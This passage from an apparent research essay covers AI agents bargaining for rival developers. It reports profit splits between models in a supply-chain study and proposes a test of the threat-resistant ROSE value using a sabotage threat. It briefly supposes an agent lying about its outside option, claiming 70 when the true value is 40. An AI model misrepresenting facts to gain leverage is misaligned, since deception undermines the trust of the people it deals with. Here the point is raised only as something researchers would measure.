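Agents for rival developers would probably run on different models. In the supply-chain study, all 1,440 negotiations between the strongest models of its three companies ended in a deal. The split of the profit depended heavily on which model was the buyer and which was the seller. Google's Gemini-3-Pro got 67 percent of the profit as a buyer and 48 percent as a seller, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 55 and 43 percent. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller.

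Gemini-3-Pro's aggressive opening offers gave it an advantage against the other two models, but tests against a copy of itself would not have predicted this. When it played itself, the two sides divided the profit almost equally because those offers met equally aggressive replies. When Qwen3-Max played both sides, the buyer took 91 percent of the profit, which was as much a sign of a soft seller as of a tough buyer.

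Models from the same company did not necessarily bargain alike either. When each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer got 38 to 42 percent of the profit with OpenAI's three models, but 53 to 91 percent with Alibaba's three. Even two copies of one model usually needed several rounds to agree, so sharing a model does not seem to be enough to make agents settle at once on the same bargaining solution, as agents that reason alike might in theory do.

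These pairings do not yet closely resemble a negotiation between rivals. The same researchers wrote the instructions for both sides, told the agents how the payoffs worked, and set the stakes. Neither OpenAI nor Google had prepared its model to bargain against the other's. In Project Deal, every agent was a version of Claude, and the agents represented colleagues trading things like ping-pong balls. Developers negotiating over a pause or a dangerous vulnerability could give their agents special training, private forecasts and weeks to prepare.

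Developers might not let a language model choose the offers. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) describes a tournament that put language models in a market with other kinds of negotiating program. The language models lost to the two strongest of these in the large majority of comparisons. A developer could use a conventional program to decide on terms and a language model to write the messages. Such an agent would have fewer of the habits seen in these experiments, and its developer could program a bargaining solution such as the ROSE value into it directly.

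### The missing test of the ROSE value

None of these studies tests the ROSE value or any other threat-resistant solution. The bargaining experiments don't include weapons, and in the experiment with threats, the target can only give in or refuse, not bargain.

As a first test, researchers could give the payoff table for Alder and Birch to two agents from different companies, let Birch's agent commit to sabotage, and vary the damage. Birch's total would rise with the damage if the agents followed the coco value, but stay at 40 if they followed the ROSE value. The agents might also follow neither and split the 100 equally, since the models in the supply-chain study tended strongly towards equal shares.

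The researchers could then hide whether acting alone is worth 40 or 70 to Birch. Agents instructed to follow the ROSE value should still ignore the size of the weapon. The test would also show how often Birch's agent claims 70 when the true value is 40, and whether Alder's agent concedes or risks losing the deal.
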